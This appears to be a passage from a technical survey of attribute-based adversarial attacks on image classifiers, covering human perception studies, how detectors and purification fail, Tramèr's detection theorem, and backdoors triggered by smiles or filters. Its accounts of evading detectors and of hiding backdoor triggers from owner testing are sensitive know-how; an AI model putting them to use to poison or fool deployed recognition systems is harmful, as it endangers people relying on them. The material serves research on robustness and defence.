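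A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A cartoon of a cat is easy to label but doesn't look like a photograph. If an attack turns a woman's face into a convincing man's face, the picture looks real but its correct label has changed. A viewer may miss a slight smear around a pair of glasses in a single photograph, but would know where to look if the original were next to it.

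Most of the attacks in these studies could change far more than a few attributes, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks limited to a few.

### Does the label still hold?

Song and colleagues needed a label test because they generated their images from scratch and had no originals to supply the true labels. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to label each image. Workers could also answer "N/A" if an image didn't look legitimate or belonged to no class. Five workers judged each image, and the majority vote decided its label. The majority was right on 99.6% of ordinary handwritten digits, so careless answers can't explain much of what follows.

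The team made 1,000 images of each digit to fool each of two classifiers with certified defences. Every image fooled its classifier, so the team could have reported a 100% success rate without the workers' labels. But the workers gave the intended label to only 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. For the 1s, those figures were just 48.3% and 57.3%, while for the 8s both were over 96%. The search for a 1 that the classifier would misread seems to have often produced something that wasn't a 1.

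In targeted attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, the success rate after the same check was 85.2% for handwritten digits, 84.2% for photographed house numbers and 91.1% for faces labelled male or female. All five workers agreed on only about 55% of the faces. A majority vote doesn't show how much people disagree, because a label that 80% of people would give a face wins a five-person vote 94% of the time.

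Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, found much stronger agreement. They used StyleGAN, a generator with separate "style" and "noise" variables. In bedroom pictures, the style variables control features such as the camera's viewpoint, the furniture and the colours, while the noise variables control fine detail. The attack changed one kind of variable until the classifier gave a wrong answer. Three workers then labelled each of 4,800 altered pictures of scenes, cars and cats. The majority chose the correct label for 98.7% of the style-based pictures and 99.7% of the noise-based ones.

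These figures may not hold for faces, because the workers in the label test saw only scenes, cars and cats. Changing the furniture in a bedroom doesn't change its correct label. But Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a classifier that labels faces male or female, and they noticed that some women's faces became more masculine and some men lost their beards.

Attacks that use diffusion models can also change an image's true label. *NatADiff* (2025) guides image generation towards the class that the classifier is meant to report. Stronger guidance sometimes made that class appear in the picture, so the team kept the guidance low. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, Dai (2026) adjusts the weights of several attributes in a diffusion model and uses a second classifier to preserve the appearance of the original class. This works only if the second classifier doesn't make the same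 mistakes as the one under attack.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), an early study, suggests that the size of each change matters as well as the number of changes. In the study, 349 workers each saw three images of handwritten digits and said whether each showed a digit and, if so, which one. The attack usually changed no more than about 14% of an image's pixels, but it could change those pixels a great deal. When the researchers also limited the change to each pixel, people labelled the altered digits about as accurately as the originals.

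### Does a single image look real?

Poursaeed and colleagues also asked workers whether images were real or generated. The workers judged 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images to be real, 74.3% of the noise-based adversarial images, and 70.8% of the style-based ones. The attack altered each image until it fooled the classifier, so the success rate was 100%.

With 2,400 images of each kind, the gap of 0.4 percentage points for noise could easily be due to chance, but the gap of 3.9 points for style is about three times its standard error. Changes to fine detail therefore made little or no difference to realism, and changes to style made a small difference. Style changes are more like changes in recognisable attributes than changes to fine detail are.

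The paper's abstract goes further, calling the adversarial images "indistinguishable from natural images". The workers also judged 2,400 real photographs, but the paper doesn't report how many they called real. The claim is roughly right if they called 75% of the photographs real, but a figure of 95% would mean that viewers could often tell StyleGAN's images from photographs, whether or not the images had been altered.

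Fazlija and colleagues compared altered images with genuine ones in a study with 346 participants. Each participant rated 50 genuine photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). The photographs were assigned at random, so participants didn't necessarily see both versions of the same one. A session included six attention checks and lasted about 18 minutes, which leaves at most about ten seconds per image. In the first three experiments, 196 of the 322 people invited remained after tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention.

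Even genuine photographs averaged only 0.92 in the first of these experiments, so a comparison group is essential. Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if an equivalence test showed that the average ratings of genuine and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. The more usual approach is to test for a difference, which a small study can miss because it has too little data.

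None of the six attacks passed the test of whether people notice the change. Three changed colours, three used diffusion models, and all six targeted a classifier trained to resist small pixel noise. The simplest colour attack shifts an image's hue and saturation and leaves its brightness value unchanged, so it comes close to changing only two attributes. But a hue shift can turn grass purple, which people could notice without seeing the original image.

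Images from DiffAttack, one of the diffusion attacks, also passed as original much less often than clean images in the small study by Shaar and colleagues.

The evidence from *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) is harder to interpret. In its study, 32 people rated the realism of traffic signs from 1 to 5. The signs came in ten groups, each with a real sign, a sign altered to look naturally worn, and signs altered with a laser or a shadow. The paper says the worn signs came close to real ones in perceived realism. Its significance test (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁵) shows that people didn't rate all four kinds alike, but this doesn't establish that the worn signs were equivalent to real ones.

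Participants in realism tests also know to look for alterations. Those in the study by Fazlija and colleagues read about common ways to modify images and had to identify the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of pixel noise in which 330 people saw examples of altered images and then judged 50 images, 40 of them altered. A guard who expects nearly every photograph to be genuine would probably notice fewer alterations.

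People can miss an attack that stays statistically close to normal behaviour. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), ten university students watched simulations of tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They judged 34% of the unattacked sequences to be false, compared with 81% of those under an ordinary attack. They couldn't distinguish unattacked sequences from those under an attack designed to be statistically hard to detect. The study is very small and doesn't involve photographs, but its result is what we would expect from the total variation distance.

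### Can viewers pick the altered image out of a pair?

Song and colleagues paired each of their generated digits with a random genuine digit and asked workers to identify the generated one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they increased ordinary pixel noise until it fooled the same two classifiers about as often, with success rates between 83% and 89% for all the attacks. Workers picked out the noisy digits 92.9% of the time for one classifier and 87.6% for the other, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated digits.

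The generated digits were therefore less noticeable than heavy noise, but far from undetectable. The test included no generated digits without an attack, so it doesn't show whether the workers noticed the effects of the attack or those of the generator. The StyleGAN study suggests that the generator may have caused much of the difference.

We can use the earlier Gaussian model to estimate how well the same workers would have done with single images. Suppose a viewer's impression of how fake an image looks follows N(0, 1) for genuine images and N(Δ, 1) for altered ones. A viewer who sees one image is right with probability Φ(Δ/2). A viewer who sees one of each picks the altered image with probability Φ(Δ/√2), because the second image provides extra evidence. A score of 76.8% in pairs corresponds to about 70% for single images, and 92.9% corresponds to 85%.

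This conversion doesn't apply when the altered image is paired with its own original, because the viewer can compare the two point by point. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) used such pairs. Its attack limits how far each unit in a chosen layer of a neural network can move, measured in percentiles of that unit's usual range. With a limit of ten percentiles, a unit at the 50th could move anywhere between the 40th and the 60th. The attack can move every unit in the layer, so it doesn't limit the number of attributes that change.

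For each setting of each attack, viewers saw 100 pairs of images for five seconds each and chose the image in each pair that looked unreal. Three people judged each pair. The study covered 37 settings and had 252 participants. The table gives results for attacks on an adversarially trained classifier. An attack counted as successful if the true label was not among the classifier's top five answers.

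| Attack | Success rate | Viewers picked the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, mild setting | 61% to 70% | 58% |
| Xu and colleagues, stronger setting | 97% | 64% |
| Pixel noise of up to 2% of the range | 37% | about 64% |
| Change of style | 66% | about 64% |
| Change of colour and texture | 100% | 96% |

Xu and colleagues say that their attack can succeed 95% of the time without people easily spotting the changes in a short time, which is a fair description of the stronger setting. Viewers picked out the altered image in 64% of 300 judgements, the score expected if they recognised it in 28% of the pairs and guessed in the rest. This is clearly above chance, so the images weren't indistinguishable. The attack's changes were still much harder to notice than those of the other attacks, especially the one that changes colour and texture.

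Five seconds may also be too short to find a subtle flaw. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) reports an even faster test, in which 50 people saw two images for a tenth of a second each and said whether they were identical. They were right 51% of the time for faint noise designed to affect neurons in the visual system. This test measures whether people can tell two images apart, which is different from judging whether an image looks real. If an attack added perfectly realistic glasses to a face, viewers would easily see that the two pictures differed, but they couldn't say which one looked unreal.

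When people see an image only briefly, altering it can even change the label they give. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people briefly saw an altered image and had to choose between two wrong classes. More than half the time, they chose the class that the attack targeted.

### What "disguised" means for an added object

An attack can also leave the original object unchanged and add something to the picture. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, generated patches that covered a sixteenth of a photograph and made a classifier output a chosen target class. They called a patch disguised if people could easily describe it but it didn't resemble the target class. They wanted to learn which realistic features mislead a classifier, and they say fooling people was not their main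 goal.

To produce such patches, they added four terms to the quantity that the attack minimises:

λ₁R + λ₂F + λ₃H − λ₄T.

R is large when neighbouring pixels vary sharply. F is large when a GAN's discriminator classifies the patch as fake. H measures a classifier's uncertainty about the patch, so lowering it makes the patch look like some definite class. T is the classifier's loss for the target class, and the minus sign favours patches that don't look like the target. The λs set the weight of each term.

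Casper and colleagues tested each disguise by showing the patch alone to the attacked network, and counted it as a success if the network did not classify the patch as the target class. No human judges took part, and a network that the patch can fool is a poor substitute for them. The team compared seven versions of the attack and ran each until they had 250 disguised patches. Only a chart shows the share of patches that passed the test, and the team describes the disguises as effective "but imperfect".

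One patch had "pufferfish" as its target but looked like a crane at full size. The team thought its pattern and colours also resembled a pufferfish, and that this might be more noticeable once the patch was shrunk to fit into a photograph. They noted that such a resemblance is easier to see if you already know the target.

The team printed the best ten of another 100 disguised patches and photographed them next to nine everyday objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 31%. Ordinary pictures of the target class, used as patches in digital images, gave an average of 0.24%.

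A disguised patch can still be obvious. In one example, pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee made the classifier label the image "fly" with 97% confidence. The traffic light doesn't look like a fly, but anyone viewing the photograph would notice it.

### Why image-quality scores can't replace viewers

Many papers report the Fréchet inception distance (FID) instead of a human study. To calculate it, researchers run two sets of images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and record a list of features for each image. If the two sets have mean features μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

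FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A low FID therefore means that the two sets have similar averages and spreads, but individual images may still look wrong.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among genuine images, and an attack moves it by 5 in one image out of a hundred. The FID is then about 0.016. Moving the feature by 0.13 in every image gives about the same score. A viewer might immediately notice the ruined image in the first set but see no change in the second.

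The score is even less useful for a single image. Because one image has no spread, the score would mostly measure how far the image is from the average, so an unusual but genuine photograph would score worse than a bland fake.

FID also depends on which images researchers use for comparison. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 study of searches in Stable Diffusion, one set of attacked images scored slightly better than the original photographs, even though altered photographs can't look more genuine than the originals.

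Some scores compare each altered image with its original. Xu and colleagues found that one of these, the structural similarity index, broadly matched their viewers' judgements of the attacks. Such scores can help rank attacks, but they penalise any large change, including the addition of a realistic pair of glasses. They also don't show how high a score must be before people stop noticing the change.

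Fazlija and colleagues gave the rating task to GPT-4o, a model that can describe and judge images. It consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks. They suggest using it for preliminary screening, but it would have missed many images from the other two attacks, which also failed the test with human viewers.

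## Do automatic detectors notice the change?

Detectors that reliably catch adversarial noise can miss almost all broader changes to an image. In one test, a detector flagged 99.6% of noisy images but only 0.04% of images with an altered style. Most of the attacks could change many attributes at once, as in the studies with human viewers.

### What detectors check

Nobody knows the distributions that the best possible detector would need, so each real detector checks for a particular trace that adversarial noise tends to leave.

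A likelihood test flags images that a generative model calculates to be improbable. An activation test examines the classifier's internal activations. If a noisy image of a robin gets the label "toaster", for example, its activations in the early layers may still resemble those of other robins. A smoothing test blurs or compresses the image, which removes faint noise, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. A reconstruction test passes the image through a generative model's encoder and decoder. A model trained only on genuine images tends to reproduce noise badly, so a large difference between the image and its copy is suspicious.

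The table gives the traces we should expect if an attacker uses a good generator to add a smile or a pair of glasses.

| Test | Expected trace of the added attribute |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Weak, unless the value is extreme or clashes with other attributes |
| Activations | Uncertain, because something inside the classifier must still go wrong |
| Smoothing | Weak, because glasses survive blurring |
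| Reconstruction | Weak, because a generator that can draw glasses can also reproduce them |

A detector's detection rate is the share of altered inputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags every input catches every attack. The gap between the two rates cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of altered and genuine inputs. A large gap therefore proves that the altered inputs are detectable, but a small gap doesn't prove that they are undetectable, because the detector may be checking for the wrong trace.

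### Changes of style

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, tested two activation-based detectors on images with an altered style. (The same group later developed the percentile-limited attack in the last section.) Their attack uses the first layers of an image classifier to turn a picture into grids of numbers called channels. It treats the average and spread of each channel as style, and the pattern of high and low values within it as content. It then changes the averages and spreads, keeps the patterns, and uses a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. The attack can adjust two numbers for every channel, so it isn't limited to a few attributes.

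In four example images, the largest change to a pixel value ranged from 121 to 192 out of 255. Viewers who saw each altered image next to its original for three seconds still chose the altered one as more realistic 41.9% of the time.

One of the detectors, The Odds Are Odd, adds random noise to an image and measures the resulting change in the activations just before the classifier's final scores. The other, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, finds the training images with the most similar activations and checks whether their labels match the classifier's prediction.

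| Detector | Dataset and network | Genuine images flagged | Noisy images flagged | Style-altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Odds Are Odd | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.95% | 99.61% | 0.04% |
| The Odds Are Odd | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 19.20% | 99.40% | 25.30% |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | CIFAR-10, the detector's default network | Not reported | 3.92% | 1.95% |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Not reported | 11.32% | 5.42% |

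On CIFAR-10, The Odds Are Odd flagged style-altered images less often than genuine ones. This may be because the detector responds to answers that random noise easily disturbs, and because errors caused by style are at least as stable as correct answers. Xu and colleagues don't explain the failure, but say the detector should in theory have worked against their attack.

On ImageNet, the detection rate was six percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate, which gives an accuracy of about 53% on equal numbers of genuine and altered images. This result may understate the detector's ability, because its designers hadn't published their ImageNet settings and the team couldn't tune it to raise fewer false alarms. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also missed most of the noisy images, so its failure on style changes is little evidence that they are especially hard to detect.

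The style attack was not adaptive, meaning it used neither the detectors nor any knowledge of them, which makes the missed detections more striking. The 99% figure also overstates how reliable the detector is against noise, because other researchers had already bypassed it in 2019 with an attack designed against it.

### Likelihood tests

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested whether likelihood can be used to detect adversarial noise. They used a flow model, a generative model that maps images to latent vectors and back, and can calculate the exact probability density of any image. Each class has its own bell curve in the latent space, so the same model can classify an image and measure how probable it is.

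The detector rejects any image whose likelihood is below the team's threshold. It accepted every genuine test image from MNIST but wrongly rejected 21.4% of those from CIFAR-10.

The team tried two standard attacks. The Carlini and Wagner attack uses the model's gradients to find a small change that alters the label, while the boundary attack uses only the model's answers. The last two columns of the table give the joint success rate, which counts an attack only if it both fools the classifier and passes the detector (Malinin and Gales, 2018, *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*). The results are for one of the two model versions the team attacked.

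| Dataset | Attack | Fooled the classifier | Also passed the detector | Also passed, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0% | 17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 82% | 43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 97% | 0% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 100% | 67% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged every successful image from the first attack but only a third of those from the boundary attack, although both attacks had the same limit on the size of the change. It also flagged more than a fifth of genuine images, so it was little better than guessing against the boundary attack. Testing only the first attack would have suggested that likelihood exposes adversarial noise on CIFAR-10.

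The last column is there because of Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, which introduced adaptive testing for detectors. They bypassed the ten detectors mentioned earlier by attacking each one along with its classifier. Fetaya and colleagues warn that tests without such an attack have led to drastically false claims of robustness.

Adaptive attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the detector's quality. On MNIST, the adaptive boundary attack never succeeded, while the ordinary version passed the detector 43% of the time. An attacker who knew about the detector could still have used the ordinary version, so 43% is the better estimate of the risk.

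#### Why improbable images can pass

To find out why the detector worked so much better on MNIST, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of genuine images from different classes. A half-and-half blend of a cat and a truck looks like a double exposure, and a good model of photographs should assign it a low probability. The team tested 1,179 pairs from CIFAR-10, using only images that the detector accepted and the model classified correctly. Every blend passed, and on average the model assigned the blends a slightly higher probability than the genuine images. On MNIST, only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs had all their blends pass.

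They attribute the difference to how much of an image is unrelated to its class. Knowing that a handwritten digit is a 7 lets us predict most of its pixels, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't tell us the cat's pose, position or background. A ten-class model can assign 99.999% probability to one class if the image's log-likelihood under that class is about 14 higher (in natural logarithms) than under each of the others. But the log-likelihood of a whole image is in the thousands and varies between images by much more than 14.

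The team confirmed this by placing MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods for the blended images behaved as they had on CIFAR-10.

A change to one attribute is hard to detect this way for the same reason. If one face in ten wears glasses regardless of its other attributes, adding glasses lowers the log-likelihood under a perfect model by ln 9, or 2.2, and removing them raises it by the same amount. This change is small compared with the standard deviation of 16 in the log-likelihood of genuine codes in the earlier Gaussian model with 512 attributes.

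In that model, a likelihood test is the same as checking the sum of squares. If an attack moves one attribute by one standard deviation, the test is right about 50.6% of the time, compared with 69% for a detector set up to check only the attribute that moved. The test does much better against large shifts. The earlier example with five attributes of equal weight needed a shift of length 10.1, which the test would recognise about 93% of the time. Likelihood is therefore most useful when the attacker changes attributes the classifier hardly relies on.

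#### An undetectable attack on a nearly perfect model

Fetaya and colleagues also prove that even a nearly perfect generative model can't guarantee that likelihood will detect adversarial inputs. Their example has high-dimensional data and two equally common classes. Almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and almost all of class 1 lies much further out. The ball itself contains a few members of class 0 and far fewer of class 1. The model matches class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell.

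With 1,000 dimensions and a shell 0.1 thick, the ball makes up only about one part in 10⁴¹ of the combined volume of the ball and shell. The model therefore assigns almost no probability to class 0 inputs inside the ball and labels everything there as class 1. If the ball contains one in 10,000 members of class 0 and one in 100 million members of class 1, the model is almost always wrong there, though this hardly affects its overall accuracy. But nearly every member of class 0 is within 0.1 of the ball, so an attacker can move it inside, where the model mislabels it with high confidence and assigns it a higher likelihood than before.

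Only a likelihood test would miss this attack. A detector that measured distance from the centre would catch every altered input with almost no false alarms, because just one genuine input in 20,000 lies inside the ball. The density there is still high because the ball is so small. A high likelihood therefore doesn't prove that a set of inputs, as a whole, resembles genuine data.

### Cleaning the input first

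Purification tries to clean every input before it reaches the classifier, rather than flagging suspicious ones. DiffPure, a well-known version, adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The random noise masks the adversarial noise, and the diffusion model fills in details that are likely in genuine images. JPEG compression is a simpler way to discard fine detail.

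Diffusion-based purification should make few changes to an image that already has high probability under the diffusion model. If an attacker adds realistic glasses to a face, the purifier will probably leave them in place. A purifier that removed them would also remove glasses from photos of people who really wear them.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*. Their attack guides a diffusion model to produce an image that matches a text description but fools a classifier, rather than editing a photograph. They compared it with a standard noise attack and three earlier attacks based on diffusion models. When they used ResNet-50 to design the attacks and tested them on six undefended classifiers, theirs succeeded 62.0% of the time on average and the noise attack 41.5%.

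DiffPure noticeably reduced the success of the noise attack. It also reduced the success of Hu and colleagues' own attack in most cases, but they describe the effect as limited. The success rate of AdvDiff, one of the earlier diffusion-based attacks, rose after purification. With JPEG compression at quality 75, Hu and colleagues' attack was the only one whose success rate consistently stayed above 80% when the target was also the classifier used to design it.

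This is roughly what we would expect if purification mainly corrects off-manifold inputs. But AdvDiff had succeeded only 4.9% of the time in the undefended test with ResNet-50, so the rise may partly come from errors purification introduced. SD-NAE, another diffusion-based attack, also remained effective under DiffPure. Hu and colleagues suspect that SD-NAE's high success on other classifiers comes partly from changes to the meaning of the whole picture. If the meaning changed enough, the classifier's new answer may have been correct.

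The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded after the images were cleaned, not how often they were detected, and the paper doesn't describe tailoring any attack to the two defences. The results are still relevant to smoothing tests, because a detector that compares labels before and after JPEG compression won't flag an image that keeps the same wrong label. The attacks could change almost anything in the image, including the background, so the experiment doesn't show how often a change to one attribute would succeed after cleaning.

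### Marks of synthesis

An input from a generator may still be detectable as artificial. A defender who expects photographs straight from a camera could reject every generated image, without knowing whether it was meant to fool a classifier.

Some detectors identify synthetic images with a reconstruction test that interprets the error in the opposite way from the test described earlier. A generator's own encoder and decoder can usually reproduce its images more accurately than real photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests that an image is synthetic. In the earlier test, a large error suggests adversarial noise. An attack made through a generator may therefore pass the earlier test but be flagged as synthetic by this one, because its reconstruction error is small.

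*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tested three such detectors on 300 generated and 100 real images. The detectors worked best when they used the encoder and decoder that matched the generator. With the pair from Flux, for example, they were reliable only for images generated by Flux. Combining several pairs covers more generators, but didn't always work as well as the best single pair.

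All three detectors became unreliable after small adversarial changes to the generated images. Such detectors are usually scored by the probability that they rate a random generated image as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pixel changes of three or four steps out of 255 generally lowered the score to 0.5 or below. Demchenko and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they relied on similarity scores rather than human viewers. Compression and blurring also made the detectors less accurate on images without adversarial changes.

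Detectors that use a trained classifier aren't necessarily safer. Demchenko and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Carlini and Farid in which an attack lowered one such detector's score from 0.95 to 0.22 without access to its internals.

Even a perfect detector of synthetic images would solve only part of the problem. On a website where people routinely retouch their portraits with AI tools, it would flag many harmless pictures along with the adversarial ones. A passport office that accepts only unedited photographs would have good reason to reject any image the detector flagged. But the detector wouldn't catch somebody who wears real glasses to fool the system, because that photograph would be unedited.

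### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector for changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a robust classifier for changes up to ε/2. Detection therefore has less of an advantage over robust classification than it seems to, even though a detector can reject a suspicious image without working out what it shows.

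In this setting, the model either gives a label or abstains. It must label the original image correctly, and for every altered version within ε it must either give the correct label or abstain. The classifier built from this model takes an image that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2, searches all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be correct.

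The search is usually impossible to carry out. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to four steps in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 2,932 digits. Tramèr therefore presents the result as a check on published claims. He examined 14 detectors and found that the claimed results of 12 would imply a classifier far more robust than any known, although too slow to use. The classifier would also need no more training data than the detector did. The more likely explanation is that most of the 12 detectors would fail against a better attack, though such classifiers may exist and nobody has found a fast version.

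The theorem applies only to detectors that work against *every* change up to ε. A detector that catches 99% of the images from one attack doesn't meet this condition, but it may still be useful against that attack. The theorem also requires that the true label stay the same for changes up to ε, which is less certain for changes to attributes than for faint noise.

#### What the theorem means for attributes

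The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so we can apply it to attributes. If distance is the number of attributes changed, a robust detector for any change to two attributes gives a robust classifier for any change to one. The theorem halves the number of attributes and rounds down, so it guarantees no robustness to attribute changes if the detector covers only one attribute.

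The other way is to choose one attribute in advance and measure how far it moves. A robust detector for changes to glasses of up to two standard deviations would give a robust classifier for changes of up to one. The classifier would search along a single line, which might take only a hundred trial images if a generator could adjust the glasses accurately. With few attributes, a defender who has a robust detector is therefore close to having a robust classifier that is fast enough to use.

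### Genuine inputs that the model gets wrong

Another way to detect attacks is to train a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, as Malinin and Gales do. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they suggest using pictures from other classes as the unfamiliar examples. The detector then flags any image if the classifier is too uncertain about it. They report that this detected adversarial noise better than two older measures of uncertainty. An attack must now change the classifier's answer without raising its uncertainty, and they report that such attacks were hard to construct even with full knowledge of the detector.

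Detection works best when altered images are unlike the training data, but classifiers also make errors on images that resemble it. Malinin and Gales describe "natural adversarial attacks", which are ordinary images near the original that the classifier labels differently. Some of these belong to another class, so the new label is correct, but others belong to the original class and are misclassified. Malinin and Gales argue that no defence can rule out such cases, because classes overlap and so every model makes some errors.

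The limiting case is a genuine, unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker can use it for the same purpose as an adversarial example, although strictly it isn't one. It contains no adversarial noise or marks of synthesis, so a purifier has nothing to remove. Finding one takes no special skill. The two accuracy figures for the gender classifier in the 2019 face study imply error rates of 0.3% and 4.4%, so an attacker would have to look through about 330 or 23 photographs on average to find one. An attacker who has to use his own face has fewer photographs to choose from and may find none that works.

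TV is close to 1 in this case because it equals the share of genuine images that the classifier gets right, whereas in the glasses example it was the share of genuine visitors without glasses. With an error rate of 1%, TV is 0.99, so a detector could in principle catch every one of these images and wrongly flag only 1% of genuine ones. But it would have to identify which images the classifier gets wrong, and with only two labels, that would be enough to correct every mistake by switching the label.

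## Can an ordinary attribute serve as a backdoor trigger?

An attacker who can influence training can teach a model to react to an ordinary attribute such as a smile, and in experiments such triggers have worked up to 99% of the time. However, people who happen to smile can also set off the backdoor, and the model's owner may notice the resulting mistakes. The most successful attacks have used rare or extreme values of common attributes, which are less likely to set off the backdoor by accident but make the altered inputs less typical of genuine data.

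### What control over training changes

A test-time attack can use an attribute only if the model already relies on it more than it should. In the earlier example with 512 equally weighted attributes, flipping the label by changing a single attribute required shifting it by 22.6 standard deviations. But a backdoor attacker can change the weights by supplying training examples in which an attribute always appears with the target label, so that the model learns to rely on it.

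A neural network can learn to ignore faint smiles and react only to broad ones. This suits a backdoor better than simply giving smiles more weight, which would make even faint smiles push the model's answer slightly towards the target. Suppose smile strength follows N(0, 1) among genuine faces, and the backdoor must react to no more than 5% of them. It must then ignore any smile weaker than 1.64. If the attacker strengthens every smile by 2 standard deviations, the backdoor works on 64% of the altered faces, and if they strengthen it by 4, it works on 99%.

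Attackers can gain this influence in several ways. The team that planted the reading-glasses backdoor in 2017 added images to the training data. Somebody hired to label images could mislabel a few without altering any, and a supplier of pretrained models could tamper with the model itself. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tampered with a network that extracts features from faces. Using software to draw thicker eyebrows onto each face then triggered the backdoor in 97% to 99.9% of cases.

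### Filters and facial expressions

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) tested two kinds of trigger on face recognition. One was a filter from the photo-editing app FaceApp that made a face look older, younger, made-up or smiling, and the other was a real facial expression. The team chose expressions because a border officer can't remove them, whereas the officer can ask travellers to take off their glasses.

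For the filters, they trained a network to recognise ten celebrities, with roughly 250 to 550 photographs of each. They added filtered photographs of one celebrity labelled as another, so the backdoor was meant to work for only one person. For the expressions, they used ten people from CelebA and labelled anyone who showed the expression as the target. The lower and higher poisoning rates in the table are 10% and 15% for filters, and 33% and 50% for expressions.

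| Trigger | Success at the lower rate | Success at the higher rate | Clean accuracy at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young-age filter | 67% | 95% | 93% |
| Smile filter | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Old-age filter | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Makeup filter | 58% | 68% | 93% |
| Natural smile | 70% | 90% | 94% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% | 96% |
| Raised eyebrows | 40% | 70% | 86% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% | 94% |

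These rates come from very few images. The team tested each expression on ten photographs, so 70% means seven of them, and the apparent decline for narrowed eyes is a difference of one photograph. The filters also seem to have been tested on few images. The exact rate for the young-age filter, 94.73%, matches 18 successes out of 19, and the rate for makeup matches 13 out of 19. A difference of five images could be due to chance. The study shows that these attributes can work as triggers, but it can't reliably rank them.

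The high poisoning rates for expressions seem to be shares of the images labelled as the target rather than of all the training data. Each person had about 20 clean training photographs. If 20 poisoned ones were added to the target's, half of the target's images would be poisoned, but only about 9% of the images across all ten people.

Filters also change much more than one attribute. The old-age filter adds wrinkles and alters the hair, and in the team's example it changed 88% of the image. Sarkar and colleagues describe the filters as imperceptible in the context of social media, because software for finding near-duplicate images rated the filtered and original photographs 92% to 97% similar. Such scores don't show that a viewer would miss the wrinkles.

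### What a common trigger costs

The 94% clean accuracy for the natural smile is probably too high. Sarkar and colleagues describe the clean training faces as expressionless, and they tested triggered images separately from genuine ones. The figure therefore seems to leave out errors on people who smile for ordinary reasons, whom the backdoor would also misidentify at a real checkpoint.

Suppose 5% of genuine inputs carry the trigger, the backdoor works on 90% of them, and the model would otherwise label them all correctly. Clean accuracy then falls by 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points. If the backdoor also requires a second, independent attribute that 10% of inputs have, only 0.5% of inputs carry both, and accuracy falls by 0.45 points.

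This works only if the attributes are close to independent. If 40% of the people with one attribute also have the other, 2% of inputs have both and the loss is 1.8 points. An attacker can also limit accidental activations by making the backdoor work for only one person, as in the filter experiment. With ten people who appear equally often, this reduces the loss from 4.5 points to 0.45 without making the trigger rarer.

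Whether the owner notices the backdoor depends on how they test the model. With 1,000 test images and a normal accuracy of 95%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.7 points. The single trigger's 4.5-point drop would stand out, but the pair's 0.45-point drop would not. An owner who examined the errors would have a better chance, because images that set off the backdoor by accident all get the same wrong label. The single trigger would cause about 45 such errors among the 50 test images that contain it. Only about five test images would contain the pair, so there would be few such errors to find.

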